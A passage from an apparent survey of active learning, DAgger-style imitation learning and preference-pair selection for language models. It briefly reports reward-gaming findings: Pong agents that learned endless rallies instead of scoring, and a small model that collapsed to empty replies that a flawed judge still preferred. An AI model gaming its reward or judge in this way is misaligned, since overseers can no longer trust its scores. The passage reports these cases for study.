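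|---|---|---|
| Adult content | Over 25% | 16% |
| Hate speech | 27% | 9% |

A quarter of the errors the searchers found were pages the classifier had labeled harmless with 100% confidence. The reviewers mostly found errors on pages where the classifier had low confidence. They could have found more errors by checking only low-confidence pages, as uncertainty sampling does, but would then have found even fewer high-confidence errors.

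The errors the searchers found followed patterns. Attenberg and colleagues trained a new classifier on them, and it could distinguish the wrongly cleared pages from the wrongly flagged ones. A classifier trained on the searchers' finds did poorly on the reviewers' finds, and vice versa, so the two methods seem to uncover different kinds of error. It is unclear how best to use the searchers' finds for training, since Attenberg and colleagues warn that too many extreme errors can damage a model.

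### Having people search for examples

People can also search for training examples before a classifier is good enough for its errors to be informative. Attenberg and Provost (2009), in *Toward optimal allocation of human resources for active learning*, compared this approach with uncertainty sampling on six text collections. The class they wanted to detect made up about 1 in 20 to 1 in 200 items.

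The researchers simulated the search by drawing half of each batch at random from the rare class and half from everything else. Classifiers trained on these examples improved much faster than those that chose their own. In a further test, they made one rare class progressively rarer. At 1 in 10,000, neither uncertainty sampling nor random selection reliably found any examples of it in 10,000 attempts.

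On a collection of newsgroup posts, uncertainty sampling did well at first and then stopped improving for a long time. The rare class, posts about science, seemed to contain several distinct groups, and the classifier confidently labeled some of these groups as not about science. Uncertainty sampling selected posts from those groups only after it had used up the posts with less certain labels.

One expert-chosen example can save a learner many questions. In a variant of the length example, the user accepts only replies of 150 to 159 words, and the assistant can ask about any length up to 1,000. It may need up to 100 questions to find a single acceptable length. If the user shows it a 155-word reply, it can find the lower limit with at most eight questions and the upper limit with at most ten. *Search Improves Label for Active Learning* (Beygelzimer, Hsu and colleagues, 2016) proves that letting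 a learner request searches as well as labels can reduce the work exponentially on some problems.

Searching usually takes more effort than labelling. On the newsgroup posts, the two approaches were equally good value when finding an example cost about eight times as much as labelling one. In practice, Attenberg and Provost could get several hundred rare web pages for about twice the cost of labelling. They also tried searching first and switching to uncertainty sampling once further searching brought little improvement. At the eight-to-one cost, this combination beat either method alone on the newsgroup posts. The classifier learned the rough shape of the class from the searched examples, and uncertainty sampling then refined the boundary.

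Attenberg and Provost also point out that studies of active learning often begin with a small, balanced set of labelled examples from an unspecified source. If 1 item in 1,000 belongs to the rare class, someone would have to label about 30,000 random items to find 30 from that class. The apparent success of learner-chosen examples may therefore depend partly on examples a person had already found.

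### What the searchers overlook

The simulated searcher had an unrealistic advantage because it drew evenly from the whole rare class. A real person would start with whatever came to mind and then see only what the search engine returned. Someone looking for hate speech might find plenty of racist pages but not think of hatred towards people with dwarfism, which Attenberg and colleagues mention as a real case. Attenberg and Provost suggest steering searchers away from the kinds of example the model already recognises. They found that fixed filters, such as lists of phrases, were more biased than human searchers. If the same filter also selects the test data, the test data will miss the same cases as the training data.

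*Tradeoffs in sampling and search for early stage interactive text classification* reports simulations in which examples found by text search helped to train classifiers for rare topics without making them generalise worse. But the searched examples did not represent the whole collection, so they gave a biased estimate of how well the classifiers worked. A developer who trains on searched examples still needs a separate random sample for testing.

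People also need to know what the model predicts. In the first version of the *Beat the Machine* task, participants had to wait up to a few hours to learn whether the classifier had misclassified a page, and Attenberg and colleagues found the design ineffective. When they added immediate feedback, people mostly submitted harmless pages that the classifier had flagged, because these were easier to find than hateful pages it had missed. The researchers had to create a separate task for each kind of error to get the ones they wanted.

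*A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models* proposes giving people more direction by summarising the model's confident predictions as readable rules and challenging people to find cases that break them. An assistant could similarly tell its user, "You seem to want replies under 150 words," and ask for exceptions. The user might then remember that coding answers can be longer, an exception that the learner would not have asked about and the user may not have thought to mention unprompted.

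Experts can also be wrong about their own preferences, or at least demonstrate something other than what they want. Bıyık and colleagues cite research suggesting that people want an autonomous car to drive more timidly than they do. A car that learned only from its owner's driving would therefore drive more boldly than the owner wants. Asking the owner to compare two driving styles could reveal the difference.

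### People who choose their own examples

*Human Active Learning* (Castro, Kalish and colleagues, 2008) found that human learners also benefit from choosing what to ask about. In its category-learning experiments, people who chose their own examples picked informative ones and learned better and faster than people who received random examples, though the improvement was smaller than for machine active learners.

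One possible reason is that people compare only a few hypotheses at once. Markant, Settles and Gureckis found in *Self-directed learning favors local, rather than global, uncertainty* that people prefer examples that settle a choice between two possibilities over examples that are uncertain across all the possibilities.

People who choose their own examples might learn more because they see better examples or because choosing itself helps. Researchers separate these explanations with a yoked design, which pairs each person who chooses with another who sees the same examples in the same order. If only the examples matter, both should learn equally well.

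*Category Learning Through Active Sampling* (Markant and Gureckis, 2010) used this design with 180 students. The students learned to predict which of two television channels an antenna would receive, based on its size and angle. One group designed antennas and found out which channel each received. A second group saw antennas that a computer sampled at random from the two categories, and a third, yoked group saw the antennas that the first group had designed.

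Students who designed their own antennas were more accurate than both the yoked students, who saw another student's designs, and the students who saw random antennas. This was true whether the rule depended on one feature or a combination of both. The yoked students did no better than those who saw random antennas. Among the students who designed antennas, those whose designs fell closer to the true boundary between the categories learned more, but their yoked partners did not benefit in the same way.

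In *Is it better to select or to receive?* (2014), Markant and Gureckis suggest that people choose examples to test their own current hypothesis. Suppose one student thinks large antennas receive the first channel and designs a medium-sized one to find the cut-off. A yoked partner who is shown the same antenna but suspects that the angle matters will learn little from it. A version-space learner would not have this problem, because it checks every example against all remaining hypotheses. The disadvantage of receiving another learner's examples may therefore be smaller for machines.

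In the 2010 experiment, students who designed antennas could take as long as they liked and adjusted each one by hand, while the others only watched. Some of the designers' advantage may have come from spending more time on each antenna or paying closer attention, rather than from choosing. Markant and Gureckis say they did not give the watchers a similar manual task because pilot tests suggested that it made learning much harder for them.

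MacDonald and Frank (2016), in *When does passive learning improve the effectiveness of active learning?*, repeated the antenna task online. Among 52 people learning a one-feature rule, those who chose their examples outperformed those given random ones by 0.73 standard deviations, compared with 0.47 in the 2014 study. Yoked learners again did worse than the people who had chosen the same examples. The evidence is less consistent for rules that combine two features. MacDonald and Frank found an advantage for choosing, as did the 2010 experiment, but the 2014 study did not.

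These experiments show that choosing your own examples can work better than seeing random ones or another learner's choices. They don't show whether it works better than seeing examples chosen by an expert, because no one in them was taught by someone who knew the rule.

MacDonald and Frank also compared people who received a block of random examples and then chose their own with people who did the reverse. Those who received examples first improved more, chose antennas closer to the boundary and spent less time on training. People who chose throughout were slightly more accurate still, but took longer.

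Bıyık and colleagues argue mathematically for a similar order in robot learning, with demonstrations before questions. A demonstration provides the same information whenever it comes, but the robot can choose a better question after seeing it. For a single question, this order is never worse than the reverse. The guarantee is weaker for a long series of questions, because picking the best next question each time may not produce the best series.

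## Situations the expert reaches and situations the learner reaches

Uncertainty sampling and information gain are rules for picking questions. A learner that acts can also pick its examples without such a rule, because its actions determine which situations come up next. Suppose a user teaches an assistant by writing sample conversations. The user understands every request in them, so the samples never show what to do after a misunderstanding. When the assistant eventually misunderstands someone, it will have no example to follow.

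Coverage is the range of situations that a set of examples includes. An expert's demonstrations cover the situations the expert gets into, but a learner that copies the expert imperfectly ends up in others. Researchers call this mismatch distribution shift. It can happen even if every demonstration is perfect, and a very good expert can make it worse because their demonstrations leave out the situations that follow mistakes.

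### How mistakes add up

Suppose a task takes T steps and each mistake costs one point. A learner trained only on demonstrations picks the wrong action with probability ε in the situations they cover. Until its first mistake it stays in those situations, so the chance that the first mistake comes at any particular step is at most ε. After that, the learner may be somewhere unfamiliar and, in the worst case, get every remaining step wrong. A first mistake at step 1 then costs T points, one at step 2 costs T − 1, and so on. The expected total is at most

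ε(T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = εT(T + 1)/2

which grows with the square of T. With ε = 0.1%, it comes to about 5 mistakes in 100 steps and 20 in 200. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the limit as T²ε, which also allows for errors that cluster in the early steps.

Their remedy is the algorithm DAgger ("dataset aggregation"). The learner first trains on the expert's demonstrations of the task. It then attempts the task itself, the expert labels every situation it reached with the right action, and the learner trains again on everything collected so far. This repeats for many rounds. The learner's behaviour therefore determines which situations the expert labels. Because the expert labels all of them, the data include mistakes the learner made with full confidence, which uncertainty sampling would skip.

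If the learner now errs with probability ε in the situations it reaches itself, it makes Tε mistakes on average, or 0.1 in 100 steps and 0.2 in 200. For other kinds of cost, suppose the learner starts the task and the expert finishes it, and that one wrong action adds at most u to the total cost if the expert takes every step after it. Each extra step the learner takes before the handover then adds at most u times the chance of a mistake, so a learner that takes all T steps adds at most uTε.

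This guarantee has several conditions:

- Mistakes must be recoverable. If one wrong turn sends a car off a cliff, u can be as large as T, and the limit is T²ε again.
- The expert must know the right action wherever the learner goes.
- The learner must be able to represent a rule that works across all the situations collected. ε is now the error rate in those situations, which may be harder than the expert's.
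- The training method must be "no-regret", meaning that its average error over the rounds approaches that of the best single rule in hindsight. The number of rounds needed grows roughly in line with uT.

Ross and colleagues tried DAgger on a racing game whose track floats in space. Extra laps by a human expert did not reduce falls, because the laps were nearly identical and never showed a recovery. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds of one lap each. In a Mario game, the expert was a planning program that always jumped over obstacles from a distance, so a learner that copied it often got stuck against one. A learner trained with DAgger learned to get free, although many of its early examples probably showed Mario stuck in the same place. Letting the expert take some actions in early rounds gave slightly better results, perhaps because it added variety.

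### Whether expert data must fall behind

The T² limit describes the worst case, and better training can sometimes avoid it. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) prove that when a learner trains only on expert data, its shortfall relative to the expert can grow linearly with T. For this result, the learner must use one rule for all steps, be able to represent the expert's rule exactly, and train with log loss, which penalises it for giving the expert's action a low probability. If the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, the chance that the learner ever leaves the expert's path then depends on the number of demonstrations and not on T. A run that leaves the path has a shortfall of at most T, so the expected shortfall grows at most in proportion to T.

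Under these conditions, and without further assumptions, labelling the learner's situations can't improve on the guarantee. But if the expert's actions vary, as people's do, growth with the square of T can return. Foster and colleagues expect that labelling the learner's situations often helps in practice, for reasons their assumptions are too coarse to capture.

The result also depends on how one counts the expert's work. Foster and colleagues count whole demonstrations. *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* (2024) counts each labelled situation separately, and proves that, by that count, a version of DAgger can beat demonstrations when mistakes are easy to recover from. This makes sense if most steps in a demonstration repeat what the learner already knows.

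Continuous actions, such as steering angles, are harder to imitate than discrete ones. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) explains that the reassuring results for discrete actions rely on a kind of closeness to the expert that isn't achievable with continuous ones. A learner can pick the same button as the expert, but it can only approximate an angle. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in a physically stable system. It also gives preliminary evidence that expert data with good coverage avoids this problem, so an expert might fix the coverage without the learner's help, for example by demonstrating from awkward starting positions.

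DAgger also has a gap in coverage, since the expert never labels situations that neither the expert nor the learner has reached. Wang and colleagues tested a way to cover such situations in grid mazes. Their teacher first diagnosed the learner by asking which way it would move from various positions, including ones it might never have visited, then used the answers to choose which routes to demonstrate. Learners needed between 2 and 16,000 times fewer training steps than learners exploring alone. This shows that having a teacher helps, but not that this teacher beats DAgger.

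### Laskey and colleagues' comparison

Laskey, Chuck and colleagues (2016) compared the two sources of situations in *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations*. In expert-led training, the expert performs the task, while in learner-led training, such as DAgger, the expert labels what the learner did.

The first experiment used 100 random grid worlds and a simulated expert that never made mistakes. The robot had 30 steps to reach a goal while avoiding penalty squares, and 16% of its moves did not go as intended. With a linear model, which could not represent the expert's rule, learner-led training did better, though neither method matched the expert. With decision trees up to 100 levels deep, both methods matched the expert equally quickly. Both needed more data when 30% of the labels were random, but they still performed about equally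 well. The same expert labeled the data in both methods, so these results concern the choice of situations. They suggest that this choice matters most when a learner can't get everything right and has to do worse in some situations to do better in others.

The researchers then asked ten students to train a real robot arm to push one object clear of a cluster. Each student gave 20 demonstrations with a game controller, then 40 more expert-led and 40 more learner-led demonstrations. In the learner-led ones, the students watched the robot's attempts at half speed and used a mouse to mark what it should have done. After 60 demonstrations, the expert-led robots succeeded 60% of the time and the learner-led robots 40%.

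The choice of situations doesn't fully explain this gap, because the students also gave their labels in different ways. When five of them tried to reproduce their own controller movements with the mouse, the two correlated at only 0.60 for rotating the arm and 0.22 for extending it. They had to judge each mouse correction without seeing its effect. The learner-led robots also trained for only two rounds after the initial demonstrations, while DAgger's guarantee may require many more.

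Laskey and colleagues also prove that learner-led training can settle on the wrong answer even with unlimited data. In their example, the learner makes three moves and can follow only one of two rules, "always left" or "always right". The expert starts by going left. This works three times in four, and the expert then goes left twice more. Otherwise the expert slips to the right-hand side, where the two remaining moves should be to the right. "Always left" is the better rule, averaging 0.5 mistakes against 1 for "always right".

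The learner adopts whichever direction is more common in its labels. If its only initial demonstration contains a slip, the labels are left, right, right, so it adopts "always right". It then always goes to the right-hand side, where the expert keeps giving the labels left, right, right, so it never collects the evidence that would change its rule. The learner gets stuck this way a quarter of the time after one initial demonstration, but only once in 256 times after four. With expert-led data, "left" labels outnumber "right" ones by five to one in the long run, and the learner finds the better rule.

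The example doesn't contradict DAgger's guarantee, because neither rule has a low error rate in the situations collected. A learner that could go left at the start and right on the right-hand side would have no trouble. An assistant that can learn only one length limit could get stuck in a similar way if its early mistakes kept leading it into conversations that need a different limit.

### Who decides when the expert steps in

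Later systems avoid the awkward labelling by letting the expert take over the controls. In *HG-DAgger* (2018), the learner acts until the expert sees it getting into an unsafe situation and takes control. The expert therefore decides which of the situations the learner reaches become training examples. Researchers call this human-gated intervention. The expert has uninterrupted control while demonstrating the recovery, which should produce better labels than marking up a video.

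The drawback is that the expert has to watch all the time. In robot-gated intervention, the robot calls for help instead. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) triggers a call when the situation is novel or risky. It measures novelty by how much several copies of the learner disagree, and risk by the estimated chance of failing the task. A familiar situation can still be risky, such as when the robot has to fit a ring over a peg. In *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025) train a model to predict when the expert would have stepped in.

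| Task | Demonstrations only | Expert decides | Robot decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring on a peg, simulated (Hoque and colleagues) | 24% | 57% | 73% |
| Routing a cable, real robot (Hoque and colleagues) | 0 of 15 | 10 of 15 | 12 of 15 |
| Driving, simulated (Cai and colleagues) | 33% | 61% | 82% |
| Crossing four rooms, simulated (Cai and colleagues) | 1% | 20% | 63% |

The figures are success rates without help after training. Both kinds of intervention beat demonstrations alone on every task, which supports including the learner's own situations in training. The evidence that robots choose better moments than experts is weaker. In the ring task, the robot called for help less often than the expert stepped in, but each call lasted longer, and the expert supplied about twice as many actions per successful attempt when the robot made the calls. Two older robot-gated methods succeeded only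 24% and 48% of the time, so a poor rule for when to call for help can be worse than leaving the decision to the expert.

In the driving task, Cai and colleagues allowed each method 2,000 steps of the expert's attention, including time spent watching. The human-gated method in the table used about 900 steps for corrections, and the robot-gated one used about 1,900. When they trained new learners on equal numbers of corrections from their robot-gated method and from a different human-gated method, the results were nearly the same. The robot's requests therefore saved the expert's time but didn't make each correction more informative. The expert was a trained network, which doesn't get tired or distracted.

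People find constant monitoring difficult. Hoque and colleagues had ten people supervise three simulated robots at once. The robots completed an average of 9.2 tasks if they called for help and 5.1 if the person had to decide when to step in, even though the people who waited for calls also played a memory game between them. These figures measure how well people and robots worked together, not how much the robots learned.

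The timing of a takeover also affects what the data cover. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *TimelyDAgger* that an early takeover records actions the robot already performs well, while a late one can miss the behaviour the robot needs to learn. After each takeover, their method adjusts when the robot next asks for help. The robot asks sooner if the expert began by undoing its last movement, and later if it would have done the same as the expert. With equal numbers of expert actions, this method achieved higher success rates than the alternatives in most of their tests.

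A separate model can also determine when to call the expert. *Reward-DAgger* (Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2026) uses a general-purpose reward model to estimate from video how much of a task is complete, and calls the expert when progress drops or stalls. On four simulated tasks, the method's best settings detected failures with at least 96% accuracy, averaged over successful and failed attempts. Because the reward model doesn't rely on the learner's confidence, it can detect when a confident robot is stuck.

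Corrections still work best alongside ordinary demonstrations. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026) describes clothes-folding experiments in which extra demonstrations helped less and less, while corrections at the robot's own failures kept helping. But in *Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation* (2026), robots learning to fold boxes got worse when they trained only on corrections. The developers had recorded the demonstrations inside a cage and the corrections outside it, and the robots seem to have learned this irrelevant difference. The developers switched to recording whole attempts, and corrections made up about 30% of the first round and 15% of the second.

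### A language model's own text

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so its situation at each step is the prompt plus everything it has written so far. A model trained on expert-written answers learns to continue correct text. Once it makes an error, it has to continue from text that no expert wrote.

Ross and colleagues tested a simple version of this with a program that read handwritten words letter by letter, using its guess at the previous letter to help with the next. It got 83.6% of letters right when trained with the previous letter always correct, and 85.5% when trained with DAgger. The gain was small, but only one of the program's inputs depended on its own guesses. In small text-generation experiments, Foster and colleagues found that models trained on expert text did about as well on long outputs as on short ones, though the pattern was less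 clear than in their other tests.

On-policy distillation applies DAgger's idea to language models. The student model writes an answer, and a teacher model gives its own next-token probabilities at each point in that answer. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. In self-distillation, the teacher is the same model with a worked solution in its prompt.

The teacher has to provide good guidance on text it would not have written. Cho, Yoon and colleagues (2026) found in *Knowing When to Teach* that the teacher often stops doing so as the student's errors accumulate. In one Korean maths problem, the student kept writing that a dodecagon has ten sides. The teacher predicted twelve the first two times but later repeated the error. More generally, the more of a wrong answer the teacher had to continue from, the less often it reached the right result.

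Cho and colleagues therefore train on only the part of each answer before the teacher starts to agree with the student consistently. They also discard that part if the teacher can't reach the correct result from it. On average, the cut came just 7% to 10% of the way through the answer. They tested three model sizes on hard maths problems in ten languages. These are the average scores for the smallest and largest:

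| Training | 1.7 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 9.2% | 22.4% |
| Ordinary self-distillation | 9.6% | 22.4% |
| Self-distillation, teacher sees an English solution | 10.0% | 22.5% |
| The same, with only the usable opening of each answer | 11.6% | 25.1% |

The experiment shows that covering the learner's situations helps little if the teacher gives poor advice in them. With the smaller model, training only on openings from which the teacher could not recover gave 10.2%. The students in Laskey and colleagues' robot study had a similar problem when they tried to correct attempts unlike their own. All the trained models learned from their own text, so the experiment doesn't show whether that is better than learning from the teacher's.

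### Whose replies go into a preference pair

Preference pairs can use replies the assistant wrote itself (on-policy) or replies from an expert or another model (off-policy). DPO makes rejected replies less likely, which matters more if the assistant would have written them often. Suppose 40% of the assistant's replies are long bulleted lists, which the user dislikes. Halving the probability of such lists would change one reply in five. Halving the probability of a reply that the assistant would write once in a million attempts changes almost nothing directly. A pair with such a rejected reply can still help if the assistant generalises from it to its own replies, but an on-policy pair targets mistakes the assistant actually makes.

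On-policy pairs have the opposite weakness. If only 1% of the assistant's replies are short enough for the user, only about 2% of random pairs will include an acceptable one. The other pairs only teach the assistant which of two unacceptable replies is better. A user or a stronger model could supply an acceptable reply every time.

An advantage for on-policy pairs would suggest that covering the assistant's own behaviour matters, while an advantage for off-policy pairs may only mean that the replies were better. Pairing an expert's reply with one of the assistant's failures provides a better reply and also covers the assistant's own behaviour. But the two replies may also differ in tone and vocabulary, and the assistant could learn those differences instead. Having the expert edit the assistant's reply would reduce them.

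The language-model trials by Melikidze and colleagues and by Oh and colleagues each compared ways of picking pairs from a single pool, so they don't show which source is better. A direct test would use the same prompts, judge and number of pairs for both sources. It would also need off-policy replies about as good as the assistant's own, since otherwise the effect of better writing could be mistaken for the effect of better coverage.

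## Choosing preference data for language models

A chat assistant trains on thousands of labelled pairs of replies, so letting the assistant pick the pairs could save a developer a lot of labelling. Recent trials have had mixed results. Melikidze and colleagues trained models that matched or beat those trained on fixed datasets, using as little as a sixth of the labelled pairs. Oh and colleagues found that selected pairs were almost no better than random ones.

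### One round of active preference learning

Melikidze and colleagues' system handles 64 prompts at a time, and each round has five steps:

1. Thirty language models each write a reply to every prompt.
2. A reward model predicts how good each reply is. It has 20 small networks on top of a larger frozen one. The average of their scores is the prediction, and the spread between them measures the uncertainty.
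3. A selection rule picks two of the 30 replies to each prompt.
4. A judge decides which of the two is better. In this trial it was a large language model, which scored each reply for helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and following instructions.
5. The reward model trains on the new labels together with earlier ones, and the next round begins.

Once the system has gone through all the prompts, a separate language model trains on the finished set of pairs.

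Selection rules can pick very different pairs from the same predictions. Suppose a user asks how mortgages work, and the reward model makes these predictions for four replies:

| Reply | Predicted reward | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| A, 90 words | 3.0 | 2.8 to 3.2 |
| B, 130 words | 2.6 | 2.2 to 3.0 |
| C, 400 words | 0.0 | −0.4 to 0.4 |
| D, a bulleted list | 1.0 | −1.0 to 3.0 |

The rules in the trial included two older ones and two new ones:

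- Double Thompson sampling (older) draws a random value from each reply's range and takes the reply with the highest value, then draws again for the second reply. It usually picks A and B.
- InfoMax (older) picks the pair whose result is hardest to predict. That is C and D, because the chance of D beating C could be anywhere from 20% to 97%.
- Double reversed Thompson sampling (new) takes the highest reply from one draw and the lowest from another. It usually picks A and C, and sometimes A and D.
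- DeltaUCB (new) picks the pair that could have the largest gap. That is A and D, since A could be as good as 3.2 and D as bad as −1.0.

### Early results

Christiano and colleagues ran a similar loop in 2017 with video clips instead of text. They picked the clips on which several reward models' predictions differed most, but on some tasks this led to worse learning than picking clips at random. Collecting all the labels at the start was a clearer mistake. As the agents improved, they reached situations that the early clips didn't show, and the reward model had captured only part of what counted as doing well. In the video game Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so they played extremely long rallies.

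Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, reported a larger benefit from selection. They trained a reward model to check each step of solutions to maths problems, using steps that people had labelled right, wrong or ambiguous. Because a solution with an obvious mistake teaches such a model little, they gave the labellers convincing wrong answers, meaning solutions that the current reward model rated highly but that reached the wrong result. The model must have misjudged at least one step in each of these.

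"Let's Verify Step by Step" tested whether labelling convincing wrong solutions is more useful than labelling random ones. Human labels would have cost too much, so the largest reward model labelled data for smaller ones. A small selector model rated 1,000 solutions to each problem. Of the solutions chosen for labelling, 80% were the wrong ones it rated highest, and 20% were the highest-rated of the rest, right or wrong. Lines fitted to accuracy against the amount of labelled data, one for selected solutions and one for random ones, had slopes that suggested each selected label was worth about 2.6 random ones.

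The result for the largest selected set fell slightly below its trend line. Lightman and colleagues suspect that taking 200 of the 1,000 solutions left too little variety for selection to help as much. They also tried retraining the selector as labels came in, but the process was unstable and the resulting reward models were no better.

Uncertainty sampling would skip convincing wrong answers because the model is confident about them. Lightman and colleagues could find them only because they had an answer key. No answer key exists for how long a user wants replies to be, so their 2.6-fold saving may not carry over to ordinary preference learning.

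### Large gaps beat random pairs

Melikidze and colleagues tested each set of pairs by fine-tuning a language model on it with DPO and, separately, training a reward model on it. They scored the language model by its average result on four benchmarks. The table gives each model's improvement, in points out of 100, over its starting score, which was 50.6 for the language model and 29.0 for the reward model.

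| Selection rule | Pair from the mortgage example | Language model | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Any | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| Double Thompson sampling | Usually A and B | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| InfoMax | C and D | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Double reversed Thompson sampling | Usually A and C | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| DeltaUCB | A and D | 12.0 | 33.9 |

The two older rules were worse than random selection for fine-tuning. Double Thompson sampling tends to pick two strong replies. On the judge's five-point scale, its preferred replies averaged 4.86 and its rejected ones 4.58, compared with 4.75 and 1.97 for double reversed Thompson sampling. Melikidze and colleagues argue that a wide gap between the two replies' scores gives the model a clearer signal about what to do more and less often.

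The benefit for fine-tuning looks reliable. When the selection was repeated with five random seeds, the two new rules averaged 11.4 and 10.1 points, still more than twice the result for random pairs. But much of the benefit comes from one benchmark, AlpacaEval 2, which measures how often a judge prefers the model's replies. Without it, double reversed Thompson sampling's lead over random pairs falls from about 8 points to 5, and DeltaUCB's from about 7 to 3.

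The benefit for reward models is doubtful. In the five repeats, the new rules averaged 27.7 and 28.2 points, almost the same as random pairs in the main comparison.

### Random pairs hold their own

Oh and colleagues compared choosing pairs of replies at random with one active method, in models of up to 7 billion parameters. The model being trained wrote several replies to each prompt. The active method first kept the prompts with the most unpredictable replies, then picked the pairs with the largest predicted gap in reward. Both methods used the same number of labels.

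The clearest results came from a 7-billion-parameter model with three versions of GPT-5 as judges. After training on random pairs, the model beat its starting version in 53% to 58% of comparisons. After training on actively chosen pairs, it hardly improved, winning 49% to 52%. With other models and judges, sometimes random pairs did better and sometimes actively chosen pairs did, and many of the differences were small compared with the variation between runs.

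The active method got its best results by preventing collapse, in which a model learns to score well with a flawed judge but loses its general abilities. One 2-billion-parameter model gradually stopped answering. By step 500, all 16 of its sampled replies were empty, yet the judge rated them above the original model's replies more than 70% of the time.

When trained on random pairs for harmlessness prompts, this small model lost an average of 9.6 points on general benchmarks with one judge and 12.4 with another. With actively chosen pairs, it lost almost nothing. But each average covers only three runs, and they varied so much that a collapse in one run could account for most of the 9.6-point loss.

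Active selection also failed to prevent collapse on another set of prompts. With one judge, two of the three models lost more than 9 points under both active selection and random pairs. With another judge, a 3-billion-parameter model lost 9.4 points with active selection but gained 1.1 with random pairs. The evidence that active selection prevents collapse is therefore weak.

Active selection was also slow. Each cycle of choosing pairs and training on them took 181 seconds, about 20 times as long as the 9 seconds for random pairs. If a specialist were labelling the pairs, three minutes of computing might still be worth spending to get better data, but in this trial the data were no better.

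### What could explain the disagreement

The two trials differed in almost every part of the loop:

| | Melikidze and colleagues | Oh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rule | Large predicted gaps | Unpredictable prompts, then large predicted gaps |
| Source of the predictions | A separate reward model | The model being trained |
| Pool | Replies from 30 models of very different sizes | The current model's own replies |
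| Random baseline | Random pairs from the 30 replies | Random pairs from the model's own replies |
| Judge | One large language model | Several, from weak reward models to GPT-5 |
| Training | Once, on the finished set | Repeatedly, as new pairs came in |
| Measure | Four benchmarks, plus one for reward models | Win rate over the starting model, plus seven benchmarks |

Both trials favoured large gaps, so this can't explain the difference in their results, but the source of the predictions might. Melikidze and colleagues built their selector on an existing reward model, so other preference data informed its predictions before the first round. Some of the apparent benefit of active learning may come from that earlier data.

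Oh and colleagues' method used DPO's definition of reward, which compares the model with a frozen reference copy. At the start of training, the two are identical, so every predicted reward gap is zero and the selection rule cannot distinguish between pairs. Later, the largest gaps belong to pairs that the model already separates strongly. If it ranks them correctly, DPO makes only a small update. This could be why the model learned so little from the chosen pairs, although the trial did not test this explanation.

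The difference in pools is another plausible explanation, and Melikidze and colleagues have some direct evidence for it. Performance dropped substantially when they limited the pool to the 15 largest models, but a pool of only the five largest and five smallest did about as well as all 30. Their selection rule therefore seems to need a mixture of good and bad replies, which a single model may not produce.

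However, a model's own replies can sometimes be enough. *CoAct* (Xu, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) compared random selection with three older active rules on maths and physics problems. The model wrote eight answers to each problem, and a judge with access to the correct answers labelled 300 pairs in each of four rounds. The table shows the percentage of test problems solved, and its active rule is the one that combines two kinds of uncertainty.

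| Model and task | Before training | Random pairs | Active rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, school maths | 23.5 | 34.6 | 39.4 |
| Llama3-8B, competition maths | 4.6 | 12.1 | 13.1 |
| Llama3-8B, physics | 7.7 | 9.6 | 14.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, school maths | 88.4 | 93.6 | 94.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, competition maths | 69.2 | 70.9 | 70.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, physics | 35.9 | 44.1 | 52.5 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that selection matters less when the starting model is strong. The physics result suggests that room for improvement matters more than the model itself. The same Qwen model gained 8 points from selection in physics, where it started at 36%, and only 1 point in school maths, where it started at 88%. But room for improvement doesn't fully explain the gains, since selection hardly helped Llama with competition maths, where it had the most room to improve.

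Xu et al. and Oh et al. credit the same 2024 work for their active rules but interpret it differently. Xu et al. describe picking pairs where the model is least sure which reply is better, whereas Oh et al. picked pairs with the largest predicted gap. The tasks also differ. A maths answer is right or wrong, so a judge with the answer key can label even a pair that confuses the model, but a confusing pair of chat replies may have no clear winner.

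Different measures may also explain part of the split. A win rate against the starting model depends heavily on the judge, as the empty replies show. Oh and colleagues' seven benchmarks mainly test whether the model has kept its general knowledge and common sense, which better preference data might not improve. Melikidze and colleagues included benchmarks for truthfulness and following instructions, which preference training can improve more.

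To find out which differences matter, someone would have to vary them one at a time. The most useful first step would be to run Melikidze and colleagues' selector on a model's own replies and Oh and colleagues' selector on the 30-model pool.

### Problems the model gets wrong with confidence

Xu and colleagues also developed a method that needs fewer labels from the judge because the model labels the easy problems itself. If most of the model's eight answers to a problem agree, the method treats the most common answer as preferred and the least common as rejected. It sends the problems with the least agreement to the judge.

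A model sometimes makes the same mistake eight times, so the method also sends the judge some problems on which the answers agree. It picks problems that are far, in the model's internal representation, from any that the judge has already confirmed. With Llama3-8B, the model's preferred answer was wrong in 83% to 87% of these cases. Picking the problems with the lowest agreement from the same group found errors 70% to 74% of the time. Unlike Lightman and colleagues' rule, this one doesn't need an answer key to choose problems, only to label them.

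The complete method beat every alternative after four rounds because it added pairs that the model had labelled itself and new problems that the model had written to the pairs that the judge had labelled. When Xu and colleagues trained Llama3-8B on only the judge's pairs, it solved 36.4% of the school maths problems, 12.0% of the competition problems and 13.5% of the physics problems, fewer than with the older active rule in all three cases.

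### Close calls or clear winners

Zhao and Jun recommend nearly the opposite of large gaps. Their rule looks for pairs whose winner is still in doubt, and scores each pair as follows:

score = uncertainty about the gap − size of the estimated gap

Suppose the assistant estimates one pair's gap in reward at 2.0, give or take 1.5, and another's at 0.1, give or take 0.3. A rule based only on uncertainty would select the first pair. But even if that pair's gap is as small as 0.5, the same reply has the higher reward, so the label is unlikely to change the assistant's prediction. Zhao and Jun's rule gives the first pair a score of −0.5 and the second a score of 0.2, so it selects the second.

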